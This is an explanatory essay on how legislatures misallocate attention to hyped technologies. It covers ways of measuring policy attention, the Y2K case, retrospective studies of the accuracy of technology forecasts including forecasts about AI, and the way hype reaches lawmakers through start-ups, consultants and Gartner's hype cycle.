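# How policymakers misallocate attention across hyped emerging technologies

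## What policy attention is and how it can be misallocated

Policy attention is the time, staff and money that a governing body devotes to a subject through its hearings, bills, speeches, inquiries and budgets. Every legislature and regulator has a limited supply, which it must divide between emerging technologies, whose uses and consequences are still taking shape, and subjects such as pensions, hospitals, roads and wars. Legislators must decide how much effort an emerging technology deserves before anyone knows how well it will work or how many people will use it, and the people who know most about it often benefit from promoting it. Attention is misallocated when a technology's share of it is out of proportion to the good that attention could do there, given what people could have known at the time.

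So the attention a danger deserves depends on what policy can do about it as well as on its size. A modest danger that a cheap rule would remove may deserve more hearings than a grave one that no law could reduce.

In *Attention, Content and Measurement*, Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin (2015) distinguish attention, which is what political actors are discussing, from policy substance, which is the effect of what government does. They point out that a government may discuss an issue at length to look as if it cares, or pass a measure that changes many lives after hardly any debate. An account of attention should also include staff time and money, since a regulator can work on a subject for years without making a speech about it.

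### Counting attention

Much of the counting of policy attention goes back to a method that the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones devised for a 1993 book. They read only the titles or abstracts of more than 22,000 media stories and 6,500 congressional hearings on nuclear power, pesticides and other topics, and recorded little beyond the date and subject. The Comparative Agendas Project, a research network that grew out of this work, now applies one set of topic codes to debates, speeches, hearings, bills, laws and court rulings. It covers more than a dozen countries, and its American data alone include over a million government activities, according to Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman's *The Comparative Agendas Project* (2019).

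Of these measures, hearings probably come closest to measuring time spent. They also capture interest that never becomes a bill. Coders using the Comparative Agendas Project's *Hearings Codebook 19.2* mark whether each hearing mentioned a bill by name or number. But a simple tally counts a morning with three friendly witnesses the same as a long, hostile inquiry, and it leaves out the staff work behind both.

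Introducing a bill takes little effort, so counting bills measures enthusiasm more than work. Members of Congress introduced 7,532 bills between 1997 and 1999, in a decade when each two-year Congress enacted about 400 laws. But counting only laws misses the many bills that pass inside other bills. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) calls these bills "hitchhikers" and finds that more Senate bills become law inside House laws than on their own. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* reports the same pattern for Congress as a whole in recent years. A clause on a new technology in a huge must-pass bill may therefore matter a great deal but never appear in a list of titles.

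Speeches show what politicians want voters to hear. *The Politics of Partisan Policy Agendas*, a conference paper covering 1989 to 2012, measures each party's agenda using the one-minute speeches that open the legislative day. Talk like this takes little effort, but the issues politicians raise can stay on the agenda. Dowding and colleagues found that the social issues Gough Whitlam brought into the government's formal speeches as Australian prime minister never left the agenda, although both main parties soon dropped his solutions.

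Budgets show a commitment that speeches can lack, but they miss most rule-making because a ban or a liability law can remake an industry at almost no cost to the treasury. How issues are classified also affects every measure of attention. Dowding and colleagues note that when an Australian government moved drought relief from one department to another, attention to drought could seem to change when it had not. Measures of attention to technologies that span transport, trade and defence are prone to the same error, and recent counts of AI governance documents share it.

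Policy attention can be promotional, aimed at speeding a technology up through research grants, tax breaks or legal recognition, or protective, aimed at limiting its harms through safety rules, liability or bans. Total counts of attention don't separate the two. Baumgartner and Jones separated them crudely in their early studies, coding each item on nuclear power or pesticides by whether it promoted or criticised the industry. They stopped when they extended the work to all congressional hearings, because they could not define framing consistently across every subject without unwarranted assumptions. The public databases therefore leave the split to whoever studies a particular topic. Without it, a legislature could double its hearings on a technology while asking only how to build it faster, and a chart of total hearings would make the legislature look more vigilant about the technology's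 harms.

### Hopeful and fearful hype

Hype consists of public claims about a technology's future that go beyond what the evidence supports. In everyday speech, the word suggests salesmanship. The philosopher Kristen Intemann, in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022), similarly reserves it for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated risk "alarmism". Intemann argues that stirring up enthusiasm and urging caution are different aims and may call for different standards of evidence. Other scholars Intemann discusses use "hype" for both. The wider usage is better suited to questions about attention, because an exaggerated fear can take up a committee's time as easily as an exaggerated promise, and the same person often makes both claims.

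*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines how company websites, prominent technology figures and the *New York Times* presented chatbots between late 2022 and August 2024. It describes hype as combining hope of redemption with fear of doom. Fear can make a product seem more impressive, because it implies that the product is powerful. Bareis borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people already suffer. This does not show that any particular fear is unfounded, since a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it.

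Intemann argues that how much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm each possible mistake would do. In 2020 several heads of government promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 based on two studies that each had fewer than forty patients and were not randomised controlled trials. Lupus and arthritis patients who needed the drug then faced shortages, and some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments. Evidence on bisphenol A was also limited in 1998, when the reproductive biologist Patricia Hunt found that the chemical was leaching from plastic cages and damaging the eggs of laboratory mice. Hunt warned the public anyway because manufacturers were putting it in baby bottles. Industry representatives called her warning alarmist.

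If what counts as hype depends on the consequences of error, people who weigh those consequences differently will never agree on it. Part of the disagreement goes away when the claim is judged separately from the recommended action. Someone who calls the evidence limited and still wants bisphenol A out of baby bottles is taking a position on risk, which may be a good one, while someone who presents the same evidence as proof of harm to infants is hyping.

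Much exaggeration comes from confusing what a technology can do in a test (its capability), how widely people use it (its deployment) and what that use changes (its effect). A smoke alarm, for example, has the capability if it sounds when smoke enters a test chamber. Its deployment is the share of homes with a working alarm on the ceiling, which depends as much on landlords and flat batteries as on the sensor. Its effect is the number of people who escape a fire that would otherwise have killed them, which also depends on whether anyone is at home, wakes up and can reach the door.

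Bareis cites the scholar Nordmann's earlier warning against "if and then" thinking, in which speculation about what might happen comes to be treated as a forecast. Critics can make the same mistake. Neil Selwyn, a professor of education, describes the temptation to attack emotion-detecting AI in classrooms without first checking how widely schools use it ("hardly at all"). His *Start Where the Pain Is*, in Critical Studies of Education & Technology, sets out Lee Vinsel's argument that researchers who care about suffering should begin with the suffering and then look for the technologies involved, which are mostly mundane. Selwyn adds that scathing criticism of a barely used product can spread the hype in a darker tone. This is persuasive advice for researchers, but a legislature that followed it strictly would always act after the harm had occurred.

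### Too early and too late

Policymakers can give a technology too much attention or turn to it too early. This wastes time and money, and may produce a law written for a version of the technology that its makers have already dropped. They can also give it too little attention or turn to it too late. People then suffer harms that a rule would have prevented, and by then firms have built their businesses on the harmful version. Policymakers can make both errors with the same technology, for example by subsidizing it years too early and introducing safety rules years too late.

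Each error makes the other more likely, because attention is scarce. Baumgartner and colleagues note that governments cannot identify and tackle all problems at once, and staff who are drafting rules for a product that hardly exists are not reading complaints about one that is widely used. When a neglected harm finally becomes a scandal, emergency hearings take time that might have gone into preparing for the next one. False alarms also make later, sounder warnings less credible. Intemann argues that hype can reduce trust in scientists even among people who never believed it. It is hard to know how large these effects are. Chowdhury and Marler, who link excessive hype to poor decisions by both companies and the US government, consider current methods of measuring hype insufficient for developing policies to manage it.

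Judging by outcomes alone is a misleading way to find such errors. Suppose analysts put the chance of some danger at 10%, expect it to cost $1 billion if it comes, and believe a $30 million programme would halve the damage. The programme would save $50 million on average, so it is worth having. But nine times out of ten the danger never appears, and critics can say the $30 million bought nothing.

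The quiet outcome is also weak evidence about who judged the odds correctly. A sceptic who put the chance of the feared event at 1% gave a quiet outcome a 99% probability, and the worried analysts gave it 90%, so the outcome favours the sceptic by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Deciding when to start work given such odds requires a separate rule that compares the consequences of waiting with those of a false alarm.

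Hindsight bias makes the problem worse, because people who know how something turned out tend to believe it was more predictable than it was. After a disaster, an accurate warning stands out from the many warnings about other events.

### The year-2000 problem

Prevention adds a further difficulty, since a danger may fail to appear because people worked to stop it. The standard example is the Y2K computer problem. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By 1998 officials feared failures in payrolls, power supplies and the microchips embedded in lifts and aircraft systems. Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs, but only $8.5 billion of that was federal, so counting federal spending alone would have missed more than nine-tenths of the effort. On 1 January 2000 hundreds of faults appeared, but none caused serious disruption.

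Two months later the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), judged the effort justified. It based this judgment on what its members knew in 1998 and early 1999, when projections put the failure rate of embedded chips at 2 to 3%. Testing in the last quarter of 1999 cut the estimate to 0.001%, a factor of at least two thousand.

The economist John Quiggin, who had expressed scepticism in print before the date, disagrees. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argues that most of the money was wasted and that for most systems it would have been enough to repair whatever broke, an approach called "fix on failure". The best evidence comes from abroad. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British business group told travellers to stay away, but little went wrong there. The Senate committee admitted to some surprise and suggested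 that late starters had learned from the leaders' repairs, had done more in the last two months than outsiders noticed, and had workable contingency plans. Quiggin replies that if copying the leaders late was so effective, Australia should have done it too.

The lack of official reports from other countries is weak evidence that nothing went wrong there. The committee counted 32 countries that had reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. A failed power grid, however, would have been hard to hide.

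Quiggin also argues that the answer was available in advance. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, and that year passed without a reported failure in any critical system, so the best estimate for 2000 was zero. This argument is sound against predictions of collapse but weaker against predictions of a few failures. If three critical failures had been expected in 2000, Gartner's proportions would imply between one and two expected in 1999, and the chance of seeing none that year would have been about one in five, assuming failures were independent.

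The remaining dispute is narrower than the rhetoric suggests. In *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, Quiggin accepts that it was worth repairing systems that depended critically on correct dates, but objects to the campaign that reached small firms and had offices checking their microwave ovens. A reader who had written software for pathology laboratories replied by describing faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients. The evidence seems to support both views. Repairing critical systems was well judged, but by mid-1999 most of the justification for the universal campaign had gone.

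Quiggin notes that by the time politicians took up the problem in the late 1990s, it was too late for a cheap, complete fix, so the earlier neglect contributed to the later excess.

Few people inside the effort had a reason to object. A manager who argued for less work would gain little by being right and would be blamed for any failure, possibly in court in the United States. Another reader, with whom Quiggin agreed, said the press would criticise officials whatever happened. If they prepared and nothing went wrong, it would say they had wasted money, and if something did go wrong, it would cover that. If they did not prepare, it would say they should have foreseen any trouble that came, or that they were lucky but stupid if none did. Officials who expect to be judged by results alone cannot come out well, and have good reason to avoid the most damaging blame.

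A fairer judgment of a case like this depends on what was known when officials acted, what they did, and what else the same effort could have achieved. What was known about Y2K changed within two years, and calmer advice existed at the time. The Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, as The Canberra Times reported in *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. The campaign led to work ranging from essential repairs to needless paperwork. The reader who described the habits of the press also recalled filling out a compliance report for a calculator program that didn't use the date.

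Quiggin sat on the board of a government body at the time and pressed it, with some success, to put the effort into general risk management. Some of that wider benefit came anyway, as emergency managers in all fifty American states were on duty at once and in direct contact with the federal emergency agency for the first time. It is unclear whether this was worth the price. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and the 17-page official account of the programme did not compare costs and benefits.

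## How accurate institutional technology forecasts have been, AI included

Officials preparing for the year 2000 acted on forecasts, and the one for embedded chips was far too high. Governments also use technology forecasts for slower decisions, such as which weapons to develop and which laboratories to fund. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the practice to 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces and suggested what to research next. Researchers have since checked several sets of old forecasts and reported success rates from 14% to 89%. Much of that spread comes from how they scored the forecasts.

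### Keeping score

Scoring a forecast requires an event that an outsider could check, a date, someone to judge whether the event happened, and a tolerance for near misses. In 1980 forecasters expected the world's population to reach 6.35 billion by 2000. The actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so the forecast was less than 5% too high, and whether it counts as correct depends on the tolerance.

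Other forecasts are too vague to score, whatever margin of error is allowed. In 1964, experts expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without stating how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Both examples come from *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on how far to trust long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser's main conclusion was that old forecasts teach very little, partly because the forecasters seldom said how confident they were.

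When forecasters give probabilities, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a panel gives each of ten technologies a 70% chance of arriving by a set date, and four arrive. The squared gap is 0.09 for each of those four (0.3 squared) and 0.49 for each of the other six (0.7 squared). These add up to 3.3, so the panel's average is 0.33. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave every technology a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

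The panel was overconfident. It would have earned a better Brier score, 0.24, by giving every technology a 40% chance. A forecaster who could tell the technologies apart, giving 80% to the four that arrived and 20% to the other six, would have earned a much better score of 0.04.

When forecasts don't include probabilities, researchers can only count how many came true, and that share depends heavily on how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster can build a good record by predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. A fair test would compare each set of forecasts with a simple method, such as extending a trend line, applied to the same questions, but the old studies rarely allow this comparison.

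### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, who made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND and then co-founded the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book became the founding text of professional futurology. It lists one hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely before the century ended.

For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight technologists and futurists to independently grade the list of forecasts on a five-point scale (1 "Bingo", 2 "Okay", 3 "Not Yet", 4 "Oops", 5 "What?"). According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), a forecast counted as accurate only if its average grade was 2 or lower. This rule is demanding, since a forecast that seven judges graded "Okay" and one graded "Not Yet"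 would average 2.125 and fail.

The judges passed about 45% of the forecasts. They rated computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes among the best, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst.

Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. If that means they gave each item about a 90% chance, a 45% hit rate produces a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50% chance. Muehlhauser considers a more generous reading, in which "very likely" meant something like 65 to 90%, but even at 65% the score is 0.29. That reading is also hard to reconcile with the book, which gives odds of up to five to one in favour of items on a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, so the main list presumably deserved better odds. Kahn and Wiener did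 write, though, that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

Albright also sorted the hundred items into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were right, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. Albright suggests this is because steady trends in the cost and power of computing were already visible in 1967.

The computer industry's forecast may have proved accurate partly because the industry helped it come true. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling, and chip firms then planned their investments around the trend, whereas nobody organised work on hibernation around a timetable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, quotes Moore calling the trend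 "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, two senior figures at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much more flattering record in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected 81 statements about ground warfare in or around 2020 from five sources of the 1990s: a think-tank report, a Brookings book, an Army project, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 to 1, with partial credit allowed, and each graded only the subjects they knew.

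The average grade was 0.76. If every statement graded at least 0.5 counts as correct, 81% were correct. The figure rises to 89% if forecasts also get credit for identifying a line of research that is still active and promising.

Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived once any developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale, or fielded one experimentally. They chose this test because, they argued, armies often buy new weapons only when a war makes them necessary. The test is sensible for planning research, but a legislator reading "76% accurate" might imagine equipment in common use, which the study did not measure.

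The researchers excluded statements too vague to grade, which probably raised the score too. But they also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "X is possible if research on Z succeeds" became "X will be available". That should lower the score if anything, which makes the result more impressive.

But some of the surviving statements contradict each other. Two of the sources expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while the Brookings book expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. The book also ruled out electromagnetic guns, which the novelist had mounted on a gunship. One side was bound to be right, and an official reading all five sources in 1999 could not have known which.

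The study also leaves out technologies that emerged without being predicted by anyone on its list. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps their most serious limitation and say that most of the literature shares it. For a legislature, this omission may matter more than the hit rate, because a technology nobody forecast is the most likely to reach the agenda only after it has caused harm.

Information technology again did best. Statements about sensing, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Kott and Perconti's later paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), puts accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition, and recommends using such forecasts to manage NATO's research.

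### Counting the date

The largest studies, which began as work for the Pentagon, come from the Tauri Group, a consultancy whose space division later became Bryce Space and Technology (now BryceTech). Their rule for a successful forecast is stricter than the Army scientists' because it tests the date. The event can miss the predicted year, in either direction, by up to 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003.

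In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) assessed about 300 technology forecasts. Some 38 to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of those looking further. Methods based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion. In a 2012 extension for the Defense Department, analysts collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055, according to an account on the trade site New Space Economy. They again found that short-range forecasts and numerical methods did better.

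Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of long-range forecasts alone. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Analysts found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and could establish the outcomes of 435. Of those, 152 (35%) succeeded.

After setting aside a dozen extreme cases, the analysts had 423 forecasts. In 236 of them, or 56%, the predicted event had happened at some point, but roughly a third of those 236 forecasts had the date wrong.

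How far ahead a forecast looked did not seem to affect its accuracy this time. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time and those for more than twenty years ahead 36%. The choice of documents is the likelier explanation. Open Philanthropy picked them for analytical rigour, and two came from NASA, which ran many of the programmes it was forecasting and whose forecasts about space succeeded 34 times out of 65. The tolerance may also have helped, because it grows with the horizon and gives a thirty-year forecast an eighteen-year window. But it grew in the same way in the 2013 study, where long-range forecasts did badly.

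The two studies also reached different conclusions about experts. Fye and colleagues found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and numerical methods at predicting when. In the later sample, experts did worse than numerical methods on both. Expert panels made 58 forecasts, of which 19 came true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 from numerical trends. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND exercise, which asked a panel for breakthroughs it thought feasible within fifty years. The panel predicted a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The analysts guessed that they had misunderstood the prediction.

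Mullins reports that every method beat random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time, but the statistical test could only identify methods that did significantly worse than guessing. Expert panels succeeded 17% of the time and counted as beating guessing only because the sample was too small to show that 17% was worse than 21%. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, also does not find its model of guessing convincing.

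| Study | Forecasts | Judges | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Eight technologists and futurists | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s, mostly for 2020 | Ten US Army scientists | A system tested, on sale or fielded anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, various dates | Analysts | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
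| Mullins | 435, looking at least ten years ahead | Analysts, mostly with two sources each | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |

Two of these studies judged the same book. Albright's panel counted about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's innovations as correct, while Mullins's analysts counted 12 of the 32 forecasts they could verify, or 38%. The studies selected different forecasts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that changing the judges and the scoring rule moves the result by several percentage points, much less than the gap to the Army's 76%. The rest of that gap probably comes mostly from the Army study's low bar for arrival and from its subject, since nearly half of its statements concerned information technology. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that an older study by George Wise found a median of 45% correct across 18 fields, from 18% for housing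 to 78% for new materials.

### RAND's picture of 2015

In 2001 RAND published *The Global Technology Revolution*, a survey of the effects that biotechnology, materials and nanotechnology would have by 2015. A ministry might read a report like this, and judgments of its accuracy depend heavily on who makes them.

RAND correctly forecast that transistor gates would shrink to between 20 and 35 nanometres by 2015. Intel was by then selling chips with gates of about 20 nanometres. Forecasts about semiconductors are usually right.

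RAND also thought that human life spans would probably be growing markedly faster by 2015. The World Health Organization reported in 2016 that life expectancy worldwide had risen five years since 2000, the fastest gain since the 1960s. But RAND had in mind gene therapy, custom drugs and the reversal of ageing, and it expected rich countries to lead. The gains were greatest in Africa, where fewer children died and HIV treatment spread, while American life expectancy slipped in 2015. A health ministry that planned around the forecast would have prepared for the wrong treatments and expected the largest gains in the wrong countries.

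RAND predicted clothes that would monitor vital signs and deliver medicines. By 2015 shoppers could buy a shirt that recorded heart rate, so the monitoring part of the forecast was correct under the Army scientists' rule but wrong under any rule that requires common use. Clothes that deliver medicines had not reached shops in significant numbers.

RAND wrote that human cloning might not be feasible by 2015 but that rogue experimenters would probably try it. Scientists in Oregon cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013, but nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. RAND was rightly cautious about molecular manufacturing, calling large-scale effects by 2015 uncertain in the same year that American officials were promoting a trillion-dollar forecast for nanotechnology. It also correctly predicted that lawmakers would deal with privacy late and piecemeal. The United States still had no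 general privacy law in 2015.

### The record on AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AGI forecasts get more attention than any other AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues emphasise that none has resolved yet, and that people with a good record on precise short-range questions may do badly on vague long-range ones. Informal predictions have a poor record. An analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive found that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and like those of earlier predictions that had already failed.

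AI researchers have at least answered similar questions in repeated surveys. Their median answer for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, moved from 2164 to 2116.

If the 2022 respondents had already accounted for everything they knew, there was no reason to expect their successors to move the date in either direction. A thirteen-year jump in one year therefore suggests that something surprised them. Prediction markets and models based on computing power moved the same way, which strengthens the case that researchers had been too slow. The evidence isn't conclusive, because AI forecasters share social circles and incentives and can all be wrong together. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording a question about the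 same milestone can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

Some shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked subject specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, about threats to humanity and about nearer events that would later test their accuracy. One question was about an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters put the chance of this by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. On that question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the specialists' is 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

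The institute's 2025 check of the short-range forecasts found that both groups had also underestimated AI's scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The specialists were less wrong on these tests, though neither group was clearly better across all subjects. The questions were few and not independent, since a single burst of progress in language models would make several forecasts wrong at once. The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underrate technology in general. This fits the older studies, in which physical technologies disappointed more often than computing.

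The State of AI Report, an annual review by commentators who follow the field closely, publishes predictions for the coming year, which its own team later grades. The team counts 53% of the 59 predictions since 2018 as correct, or 66% with partial credit. The report correctly predicted, for example, that Nvidia would fail to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. The predictions don't include probabilities, so it is unclear whether 53% reflects bold predictions or careless ones.

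Even precise forecasts about AI can mislead, because the measure they rely on can become unreliable before the forecast date. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, dates from 2020, when the best-known model scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 a successor to that model scored 86%. Sarma and colleagues describe evidence that test questions had leaked into training data, and one study found that the newer model could often guess answer options that the researchers had hidden. A forecaster who correctly predicted 86% by 2023 might therefore still have been wrong about what the system could do.

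AI systems now make forecasts too. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points. The questions came due within months, so the result is good news for anyone who wants many cheap short-range forecasts, but it doesn't show how well either team would forecast twenty years ahead.

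### Capability against adoption

People often say that experts underestimated how soon AI would gain new capabilities and overestimated how quickly its use would spread. The Olympiad question and the direction in which surveys moved provide decent support for the first claim.

The adoption figures for 2026 seem at first to support the second half. *Goldman Crunches the Layoff Math*, published by Fortune in December 2026, cites Census Bureau survey data showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as in the previous survey. This is slow compared with how fast test scores rose.

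But slow adoption shows that experts expected it too soon only if they had predicted faster adoption, and very few of them gave a number and a date. The surveyed researchers expected adoption to be slow. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years after their date for machines that could do every task. The people who gave early dates for mass use were more often selling the technology, as carmakers were with self-driving cars. On present evidence, the claim about capability is probably right, and the claim about adoption is untested.

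TechCast, a forecasting project, has for years asked when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. It reported typical errors of one to three years on forecasts looking ten years ahead, according to Kott and Perconti. Its judges apparently relied on expert opinion rather than statistics to decide when a technology had reached 30%. That matters because the answer depends on what is counted. In the Census survey, AI adoption is just under 30% across all American firms but well above it in computing and publishing, and counting firms that have seen a change in profit would give a different answer again. Forecasters and their judges need to agree in advance which measure they will use.

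### What a legislator can take from the record

If a respected body tells a committee in 2026 that a technology will arrive by 2046, and the forecast is like those Mullins studied, there is a little over a one-in-three chance that the technology arrives between 2040 and 2052. There is about a one-in-five chance that it arrives earlier or later. In the remaining 44% of cases, the predicted event had not happened when the analysts checked. These odds are rough and come from old documents, but they are a better guide than the two assumptions committees are most likely to make, that the technology will arrive on schedule or that the forecast is fantasy.

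A committee should give a forecast better odds of being right when it concerns information technology and extends a measured trend, and worse odds when it rests on a panel's opinion about machinery, medicine or transport. The committee can also ask the forecasters for a probability and for the observation that would prove them wrong. Most of the institutions in these studies could have supplied both but weren't asked.

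Hit rates don't measure how a technology will affect people once it arrives. A forecast that smart shirts will exist doesn't help a legislator decide whether insurers may read the data the shirts collect. Hit rates also count a forecast as wrong if it warned of a danger that people then averted. The National Research Council argued that a forecast is valuable if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, whether or not it comes true. The Council conceded that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast will improve decisions, either. Forecasters could also use the argument to excuse almost any mistake, which is a good reason to keep tracking hit rates.

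The largest claims about AI cannot be judged yet. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. As of December 2026, the first of those periods has begun and the second is about to. The forecasts leave unclear whether a system would qualify if it could prove theorems like a laureate but not run a laboratory, and who would decide. A legislature that intends to rely on such forecasts, or to dismiss them, could settle those questions before the dates pass, because afterwards people will favor the definitions that suit them.

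## How hype reaches legislators

Forecasts seldom reach legislators in their original form. Typically a developer or researcher makes a claim while raising money, consultants build a market forecast on it, and journalists report the forecast. Interest groups then bring it to a committee, whose members may repeat it in a hearing or write it into a bill. Each of these people gains a little by stating the claim more confidently, usually without lying, and the original doubts tend to get lost along the way.

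### Raising money on a promise

Developers have to ask for money before their technology works. The opinion article *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* (Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis, 2025) describes how start-up incubators train founders to overstate their market size and product readiness, often with a polished but incomplete prototype. Universities also exaggerate, but more mildly. Jeffrey Funk writes in *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (2019) that their press offices commonly imply a product is close when the researchers know it is years or decades away.

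The sociology of expectations, a branch of research, explains why such promises matter even to people who only half believe them. It treats a promise as a way of gathering support as well as a prediction. Suppose a laboratory promises that a new material will make cheap car batteries. A ministry gives it a grant, a carmaker signs a partnership, and rival laboratories join in for fear of missing out. The promise then becomes an obligation. The ministry sets milestones and the laboratory hires people to meet them. By then, it is awkward for anyone to say that the material would work better in another product, such as hearing aids. Sometimes this pressure produces the promised result, as it did with Moore's law in computer chips.

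Someone other than the person who made a promise often has to answer for it. According to *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of a book on hype in the digital economy, people who make bold claims typically escape accountability when the claims fail, because the evidence comes late and the market's attention has moved on. A ministry that started a programme based on those claims still has to defend it. A legislature that has passed a tax break is in the same position, since admitting that the technology disappointed means admitting its own mistake.

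Funk suggests questions that could catch an inflated claim at this stage. Who already uses the technology, what do the customers say, and are the suppliers making money? What does it offer that the older technology doesn't, and at what cost? Are its problems shrinking? Hyperloop, a plan to send passenger pods through tubes in a partial vacuum, does badly on these questions. It would be faster than magnetically levitated trains but much more expensive, and those trains had not covered their costs.

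The questions can also mislead, because current losses are weak evidence against a technology that is getting cheaper every year. Funk counted Tesla's years of losses against electric cars, but the company made its first annual profit in 2020. The question about shrinking problems would have led to a better answer, because Funk's own article noted that battery costs were falling rapidly.

### Market forecasts and the hype cycle

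Consultants gain from exaggeration because clients who think their business is about to become obsolete will pay for advice. Funk describes a McKinsey report that forecast a 10% cut in the total energy use of the United Kingdom and other countries, based on the reported success of two young firms, DeepMind and Nest Labs. Each firm was losing more than $500 million a year. Readers of such a forecast can ask how many cases it rests on and what it counts.

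The best-known product of this trade is the hype cycle, a chart that the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995, when its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first one. The curve has five stages. A breakthrough attracts attention (the Innovation Trigger), and excitement climbs to the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Products then disappoint, and interest collapses into the Trough of Disillusionment. Buyers gradually learn what the technology is good for (the Slope of Enlightenment), and it settles into ordinary use (the Plateau of Productivity). *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) explains that the curve combines a bell-shaped curve of hype with an S-shaped curve of maturity.

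Gartner's analysts mark each technology as a dot on the Hype Cycle curve, and one analyst is responsible for each dot. They draw on briefings from sellers, conversations with clients, press coverage and Google Trends, then argue with colleagues until they agree. One analyst told researchers that 400 people could take part in a single chart. The vertical axis, "expectations", has no units. By convention, analysts don't move a dot backwards because that would admit a mistake, but two AI technologies did move back between 2023 and 2024. Some sellers change their plans to suit their technology's place on the chart, so the analysts partly influence what they are describing.

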